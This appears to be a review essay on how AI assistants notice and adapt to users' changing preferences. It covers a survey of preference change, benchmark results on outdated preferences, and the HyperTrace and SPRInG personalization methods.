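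### How often events change people's preferences

Over 13 weeks, 160 people completed seven surveys. Each time, they rated 52 everyday preferences, including ones about spicy food, crowds and risk, on a seven-point scale. They also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. In the next survey, they reported whether it had happened and rated the same six preferences again. The full dataset contains 83,024 ratings.

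Li and colleagues counted an event as changing a set of related preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of the 470 events that took place or were under way and had complete ratings, 17.5% met this standard (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). The figure would be 46% with a cutoff of two points and 7% with a cutoff of four.

The 17.5% is a rate per event, whereas a hazard rate is usually per turn. If a user has one such event every two weeks and sends the assistant five messages a day, a set of preferences would change about once every 80 days, or 400 messages, which gives a hazard rate of 0.0025. A single preference would change only about once every six months, a hazard rate of about 0.001, because on average only 2.6 of the six ratings moved in the events that counted. These figures leave out unplanned events, changes that no event caused, and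 events after which only one rating or all six moved.

Some of the movement may also be noise. If mood or carelessness independently moved each rating by three points or more 13% of the time, 17.5% of events would meet the standard by chance. An error of a little over a point in each rating would be enough to cause this. But the events that met the standard would then average about 2.2 large moves, fewer than the 2.6 in the data. The ratings therefore moved together more than independent noise would explain, although a few careless participants could also produce that pattern. The calibration leaves out events that people delayed or cancelled. Those events would make a useful comparison, because if ratings moved just as much without the event, that would suggest noise.

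The ratings also don't show whether people's tastes changed. Someone who rates climbing at three, tries it for the first time and then rates it at six may simply have learned that they like it. The survey asked about new experiences, where such learning is most likely. The participants were an unusual group, since nearly all were under 40 and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training.

### Users who outgrow what they said

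HorizonBench consists of 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users, each with a history of about 4,300 turns over six months. A program sets the user's preferences at each point, and language models then write conversations to match. Each life event has a 15% chance of changing two to five linked preferences. Li and colleagues chose this figure to fit the survey. When an event changes preferences, the user mentions the event in a short conversation without stating the new preferences. Later conversations show the new preferences in only some histories.

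One simulated user, a restaurant owner, asks for stories and imagery while getting over a breakup in September. By November, after a restaurant fire and other events, she prefers step-by-step plans. In December she is nervous about a radio debate and wants a boost of confidence. The model under test has to choose the best of five replies, including an uplifting story that suits her old preference and a three-step plan that suits her new one.

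Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, did best of the 25 models in the full test, answering 52.8% of questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. This is possible because Li and colleagues kept a question only if five models, shown it without the full history, all answered wrongly. This left 9.4% of the candidate questions, in which the reply that looks best on the surface tends to be wrong.

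Every model did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but the average difference was only 2.7 percentage points (25.1% correct against 27.9%). Every model also favoured the outdated answer, which made up an average of 29.2% of wrong answers, compared with the 25% expected if wrong answers were spread evenly over the four wrong options. Since about three quarters of answers were wrong, this excess amounts to roughly three answers in every hundred. Most of the difficulty in the full test therefore comes from something other than changes in preferences.

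The excess also depends on which language model wrote the histories.

| Model that wrote the histories | Questions | Wrong answers that were the outdated one | Drop in accuracy on changed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 981 | 38.2% | 2.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,052 | 25.7% | 2.8 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2,212 | 24.6% | 2.5 points |

The o3 histories supplied less than a quarter of the questions but account for almost all of the tendency to choose outdated answers. Accuracy drops by about the same amount for all three sets of histories. The 25% reference is only approximate, since the five replies may not be equally attractive. A better reference would be how often models choose the outdated reply without seeing the history.

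### Failing to remember and failing to update

An assistant that acts on an old preference may have lost track of what it read, or it may have all the relevant information and not infer that the preference changed. Li and colleagues separated these explanations in a smaller test with two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. For 200 questions drawn from all three sets of histories, they cut the history down to the conversations that showed the old preference, mentioned the event or showed the new preference. In another version, they also added one sentence in which the user states the change.

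| What the model read | Astra: right | Astra: outdated answer | Argon: right | Argon: outdated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 29.5% | 63.5% | 19.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 38.0% | 58.0% | 23.5% |
| The same, with the change stated | 49.0% | 24.5% | 69.0% | 17.0% |

Removing everything but the relevant conversations didn't help the models, which suggests they weren't losing the evidence in a long history. Stating the change did help, by 22 points for Astra and 11 for Argon, as one would expect if the models had the evidence but didn't infer the change from it. When they had only the relevant conversations to read, more than half of each model's wrong answers were the outdated one, so the tendency to choose old preferences was much stronger here than in the full test.

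The result is better supported for Astra than for Argon. On 195 of the questions, Li and colleagues also tried an irrelevant sentence in which the user says they cleared out their email inbox. Astra's accuracy barely changed, while Argon's rose by 4.6 points, nearly half of its gain from the informative sentence. A paraphrase that conveyed the new preference without naming it raised accuracy by 16.9 points for Astra and 6.7 for Argon, but Argon's gain was not statistically significant.

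In a third kind of failure, Astra seems to have been told the new preference but not to have picked the reply that fits it. Even when the user had stated the change outright, Astra was wrong half the time and chose the outdated reply on about a quarter of all questions. Some of the replies may have been unclear. When Astra and Argon read them one at a time, they identified the preference each was meant to express only about 82% of the time.

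Better search doesn't solve the problem of updating. Li and colleagues replaced the full history with ten turns chosen by keyword matching, similarity of meaning or recency, and accuracy fell for all five models they tried. Keyword matching found the conversation about the event that changed the preference for 18.5% of questions, compared with 22.1% for a random selection of the same size. A search for how someone likes to be encouraged is unlikely to return a conversation about a fire. Accuracy also fell, to 21.5% for Astra and 42.0% for Argon, when those two models took notes on the relevant conversations, even though they were told to record any preference that had changed.

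In POMDP terms, these questions test the prediction step. A user who mentions a promotion has not yet chosen anything, so the assistant has no new behaviour to reweight its belief with. It has to judge from the promotion how likely it is that the user's preferences have changed, and what they probably are now.

### What the scores depend on

The test's difficulty depends on how the questions were filtered. When Li and colleagues kept questions that at least three of the five screening models got wrong, rather than only those that all five got wrong, average accuracy was 11.9 points higher and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 73.7% instead of 52.8%. The lower score therefore doesn't measure how often the model would serve a user correctly in ordinary situations. The preference for outdated answers was stronger on the easier set, where they made up 54.3% of wrong answers.

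A language model also decided how each event changed the user, and people might disagree with it. To check this, three annotators answered 60 questions. For each one, they read the user's profile, old preference and comments about the event, then chose among the five possible values. The majority choice matched the designated answer 86.7% of the time. This is good evidence that the new preference is a sensible guess once someone is looking for a change. But showing annotators an event and asking what the user prefers afterwards already suggests that something has changed.

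An assistant in conversation gets no such hint, and the survey suggests that it should often expect no change. In the paper's opening example, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion starts to prefer direct frameworks after becoming a chief executive. Many real chief executives presumably still enjoy Socratic discussion. An assistant that heard only about the promotion and kept its old belief could be reasoning well about people in general, but it would be marked wrong because the benchmark's user has changed. On the 109 questions in the smaller test where the event was the only evidence, Astra scored 20.2%, no better than guessing, while Argon scored 51.4%.

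That defence is weaker for the other 91 questions, where the user had since shown the new preference. Astra scored only 35.2% on these and Argon 65.9%. In the full benchmark, the new preference appears more often than the old one in most histories, but this didn't reliably help the models. With the o3 histories, average accuracy was 20.8% when the new preference appeared more often and 34.4% when the old one did. An agent that simply counted how often each preference appeared would have done better when the new one was more frequent.

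The multiple-choice format doesn't let the assistant ask the user a clarifying question, which would often be sensible. It also counts only one of the five replies as suitable, though a real person might be happy with two.

The list of models is already partly out of date. The full test includes no OpenAI model newer than GPT-5 and no Claude model newer than Opus 4.5, and Astra and Argon took only the smaller tests. Argon's 63.5% on 200 questions is higher than any score in the full test, but it comes from a different selection of questions. Newer models did not always do better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 47.8% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 34.0%, so general progress in AI is a poor guide to how a current assistant would do.

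Li and colleagues describe several other benchmarks that test related abilities. In ICF-Bench, users explicitly reverse an earlier preference. Memora covers weeks or months of additions, revisions and deletions, and deducts marks for relying on obsolete memories. In STALE, a later remark implicitly invalidates an earlier one, and some questions wrongly assume the earlier one still holds. PERMA covers preferences that emerge or become more detailed as the user works on tasks. PersonaMem-v2 reported lower accuracy on changing preferences than on fixed ones, a difference in the same direction as the HorizonBench result.

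### Replying when the preference is in doubt

An assistant that can't tell what a user now wants may still serve them well if it recognises that it is uncertain. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* tests this by dividing the evidence about a preference into three states. A preference is established if the user has stated it and nothing contradicts it, uncertain if the evidence is partial or ambiguous, and revised if the assistant's earlier belief has become outdated. "Revised" covers the period when the assistant has reason to drop the old belief but may not know what should replace it. Once the user states the new preference, it counts as established.

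The study distinguishes five reply strategies. Three annotators read each of 500 dialogues, in five languages, and chose the reply they preferred. The table illustrates each strategy with the example of the user who has preferred short replies, and shows how often annotators chose it.

| Strategy | What the assistant does | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | Sends a short reply | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
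| Elicit | Asks what the user needs from the reply | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Confirm | Asks whether they still prefer short replies | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
| Hedge | Offers a short version and a long one | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Recalibrate | Acknowledges a change and stops assuming they want short replies | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

The pattern fits the earlier calculations of the value of asking. People want the assistant to act on a preference when it has good reason to be sure of it, and to ask or hedge otherwise. They have no clear favourite among the cautious strategies, so the study counts any strategy in the larger group for each state as suitable. However, the annotators were reading other people's conversations, and a user who has to answer the questions might tire of them sooner.

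The researchers then tested eight models on 25,006 turns of conversation with simulated users. In one version of the test, the model chose among four replies, two of which used a suitable strategy. In the other, the model wrote its own reply, and a panel of language models classified the reply's main strategy.

| Evidence about the preference | Chose a suitable reply | The same, corrected for guessing | Wrote a suitable reply |
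|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 90.3% | 81% | 83.1% |
| Uncertain | 82.4% | 65% | 36.9% |
| Revised | 83.5% | 67% | 47.9% |

When the preference was uncertain, models recognised a suitable strategy 82% of the time but produced one only 37% of the time. This 45-point gap is somewhat too large, because guessing alone would get half of the choices right. A model that could identify a suitable strategy 65% of the time and guessed otherwise would score about 82%. After correcting for guessing, the gap is 28 points for uncertain preferences and 19 for revised ones, but it disappears for established ones.

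The models failed mostly by acting on the old preference, which was the main strategy in 59% of their replies under uncertainty and 52% after a revision. They often added a question or an alternative to a reply otherwise based on the old preference. Counting every reply with any suitable element as a success raises the success rate under uncertainty from 37% to about half, which is still well below what the models could recognise.

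They were able to carry out the right strategy once they knew which one to use. When the prompt named a suitable strategy, they followed it 95% of the time. The difficulty lies in choosing it unprompted, so better instructions seem an obvious remedy, but none of the five that the researchers tried worked well:

- Explaining the five strategies and when to use each raised success by 3.0 points under uncertainty and 3.5 after a revision.
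- Telling the model which preferences were established, uncertain or revised added less than a point in either state.
- Asking it to reason step by step about the evidence first added 2.7 and 3.4 points.
- Worked examples did best, with gains of 3.5 and 4.7 points, but lowered success by 3.4 points when the preference was established.
- Generating five replies and keeping the one that scored best added less than a point.

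The gains came largely from the models hedging more in every situation, even when the user had already made their preference clear. None of the five prompts included both the correct label for the evidence and the rules for acting on it. A prompt with both would show whether the models struggle to apply a rule or only to work out when it applies.

Further tests on four smaller models, whose internal activity can be inspected, suggest that the information is present but unused. A simple classifier could identify the state of the evidence from a model's internal activity 80.5% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. But the directions in that activity that encoded the state were almost unrelated to those that predicted the strategy, and strengthening or removing the state directions barely changed the replies.

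The researchers therefore trained the models to connect the two. They used reinforcement learning, which has a model write several replies to the same message and strengthens the tendencies behind the higher-scoring ones. The score covered the strategy, the quality of the reply and whether a simulated user accepted it. They then added a reward based on the internal activity $h$ at the start of a reply:

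$$r_{\text{Link}} = -\operatorname{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,\text{Pref}(s)\big)$$

Here $P(\cdot \mid h)$ gives the probability that a classifier assigns to each strategy based on $h$, and $\text{Pref}(s)$ is the distribution of strategies that people preferred in state $s$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $P(\cdot \mid h)$ is from $\text{Pref}(s)$. The reward is highest when the model tends towards each strategy about as often as people choose it.

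Before training, the four models used a suitable strategy 48.0% of the time on average. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised this to 55.5%, and adding the extra reward raised it to 65.5%. The extra reward also helped training carry over to new personas. Scores dropped 6.5 points from the training-style test to the main benchmark, compared with 11.5 points after ordinary reinforcement learning. But simulated users still accepted only 48.0% of replies, up from 43.5% with ordinary reinforcement learning. The method requires the true state of the evidence during training, which is available in simulated conversations but usually not in real ones. It also hasn't been shown to work on large models or with real users.

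### Keeping several explanations in words

Instead of hoping that a model updates implicitly, a designer can build the updating around it. Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTrace*, have a language model keep five hypotheses about the user in plain words, such as "prefers concise implementation details", each with a weight. When the user chooses one of several replies, the language model estimates how much each hypothesis would lead the user to like each reply. If $U_k(i)$ is the score for reply $i$ under hypothesis $k$, the probability of choosing that reply and the new weight are

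$$P_k(i) = \frac{e^{U_k(i)}}{\sum_j e^{U_k(j)}}, \qquad w_k' \propto w_k\,P_k(i)$$

Suppose the user picks the shorter of two replies. Under the hypothesis that the user likes brevity, the short reply scores 2 and the long one 0, so the probability of that pick was 88%. Under the hypothesis that the user likes depth, the short reply scores 0 and the long one 1, so the probability was 27%. If both hypotheses started with equal weight, the brevity hypothesis now has 77%. This is the same reweighting as in the earlier examples, except that the likelihoods come from a language model instead of being fixed at 80% and 20%.

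The system allows for change through its language model, not through a prediction step or hazard rate in its equations. It skips turns that reveal nothing about preferences, which made up 49% of turns in one dataset. At each remaining turn, the model may revise or replace any hypothesis. When several hypotheses become too similar, it merges them and fills the free places with new ones.

At the end of a session, the system blends the final weights into its long-term memory. The weight on the new session is

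$$\alpha = (1-e^{-n})\sqrt{1-H}$$

where $n$ is the number of usable turns and $H$ measures how evenly the weight is spread, from 0 when one hypothesis has all of it to 1 when all are equal. Three usable turns with $H=0.5$ give $\alpha = 0.67$, while one turn with $H=0.9$ gives 0.20. So $\alpha$ is a learning rate that rises with the amount and clarity of the evidence, but it takes no account of how changeable the user is. One decisive session during an exam week could largely overwrite the memory of a user whose taste has not changed. Labelling each hypothesis with a topic reduces this risk only if the temporary need comes with a different topic.

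Shen and colleagues tested the system on 50 real people from PRISM, a dataset of choices between chatbot replies, and 50 simulated users from PersonaMem-v2. After the first 20 turns, it correctly predicted 61.4% of choices in PRISM, compared with 54.4% for the next best method, which keeps a running summary of at most ten points. In PersonaMem-v2, the figures were 37.7% and 30.4%. Removing the step that skips uninformative turns lowered accuracy in PRISM to 50.5%, which suggests that treating every turn as evidence of a user's preferences makes an assistant's predictions much less accurate.

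These gains can't be attributed specifically to following changed preferences, because the averages include users whose stable preferences the system was still discovering, and many users moved to a new session, often on a new topic, at around turn 20. The system also assumes that users explicitly choose between replies, which most conversations don't require. But when Shen and colleagues withheld 80% of these choices from a lighter version, its accuracy fell only from 58.8% to 55.7%.

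### Retraining on text that no longer fits

Kim and Kim (2026), in *SPRInG*, instead store what a user is like in an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a language model. At regular intervals, their system compares how well the model predicts the user's latest writing with and without the adapter. If $p_{\text{base}}$ is the probability of a text without it and $p_{\text{adapt}}$ the probability with it, both averaged over words on a logarithmic scale, the drift score is

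$$S = -\log\frac{p_{\text{adapt}}}{p_{\text{base}}} + \alpha\log p_{\text{base}}$$

The first term is high when the adapter, which reflects the user's past writing, makes the new text harder to predict. The second term lowers the score of text that is improbable with or without the adapter, such as gibberish. With $\alpha = 1$, a text with log probabilities of −2.0 without the adapter and −2.4 with it scores −1.6. If the adapter had improved the prediction to −1.5, the score would be −2.5. A garbled text with log probabilities of −6.0 and −6.5 would score −5.5, even though the adapter makes it harder to predict too.

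The system retrains the adapter on the top-scoring 30% of each period's texts. It also keeps up to 50 texts that the retrained adapter still predicts poorly. When it writes something new, it searches these texts for relevant examples and averages two predictions of each next word, one made with the examples and one without.

Kim and Kim tested a system on the past writing of 100 researchers and 100 Amazon reviewers, divided into five periods. The system had to write the abstracts and reviews from the end of each later period. They scored its overlap with what the person actually wrote using ROUGE-L, which rewards long sequences of words in the same order. It averaged 0.190 for abstracts and 0.142 for reviews, compared with 0.164 and 0.125 for CAMA, the strongest earlier method for continual training.

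Choosing texts by their drift score accounts for little of this gain. On ROUGE-1, which counts shared individual words, an adapter trained on the 30% of texts with the top drift scores scored 0.324 for abstracts, compared with 0.312 for a random 30% and 0.300 for all the texts. For reviews, the scores were 0.313, 0.312 and 0.309, respectively. Most of the improvement in ROUGE-L came from mixing in the stored examples, which raised the score for abstracts from 0.155 to 0.191.

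Each person's writing differed between the first and last periods about two to seven times as much as random samples of their work differed from each other, depending on the measure. But a researcher who moves to a new subject uses new words without any change in taste, and Kim and Kim acknowledge that not every difference reflects a changed preference. They also recognise the danger of "false drift", in which a passing topic or a burst of noise looks like a lasting change.

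The fixed 30% increases this danger, because the system retrains on that share of the texts even when the user has not changed. The store of difficult examples could cause the opposite problem. After a real change of style, the retrained adapter may predict texts in the old style worst, so the system could keep them and use them when a similar topic comes up. Retraining only when the scores are unusually high for that user, and recording the date of each stored text, would address both problems.
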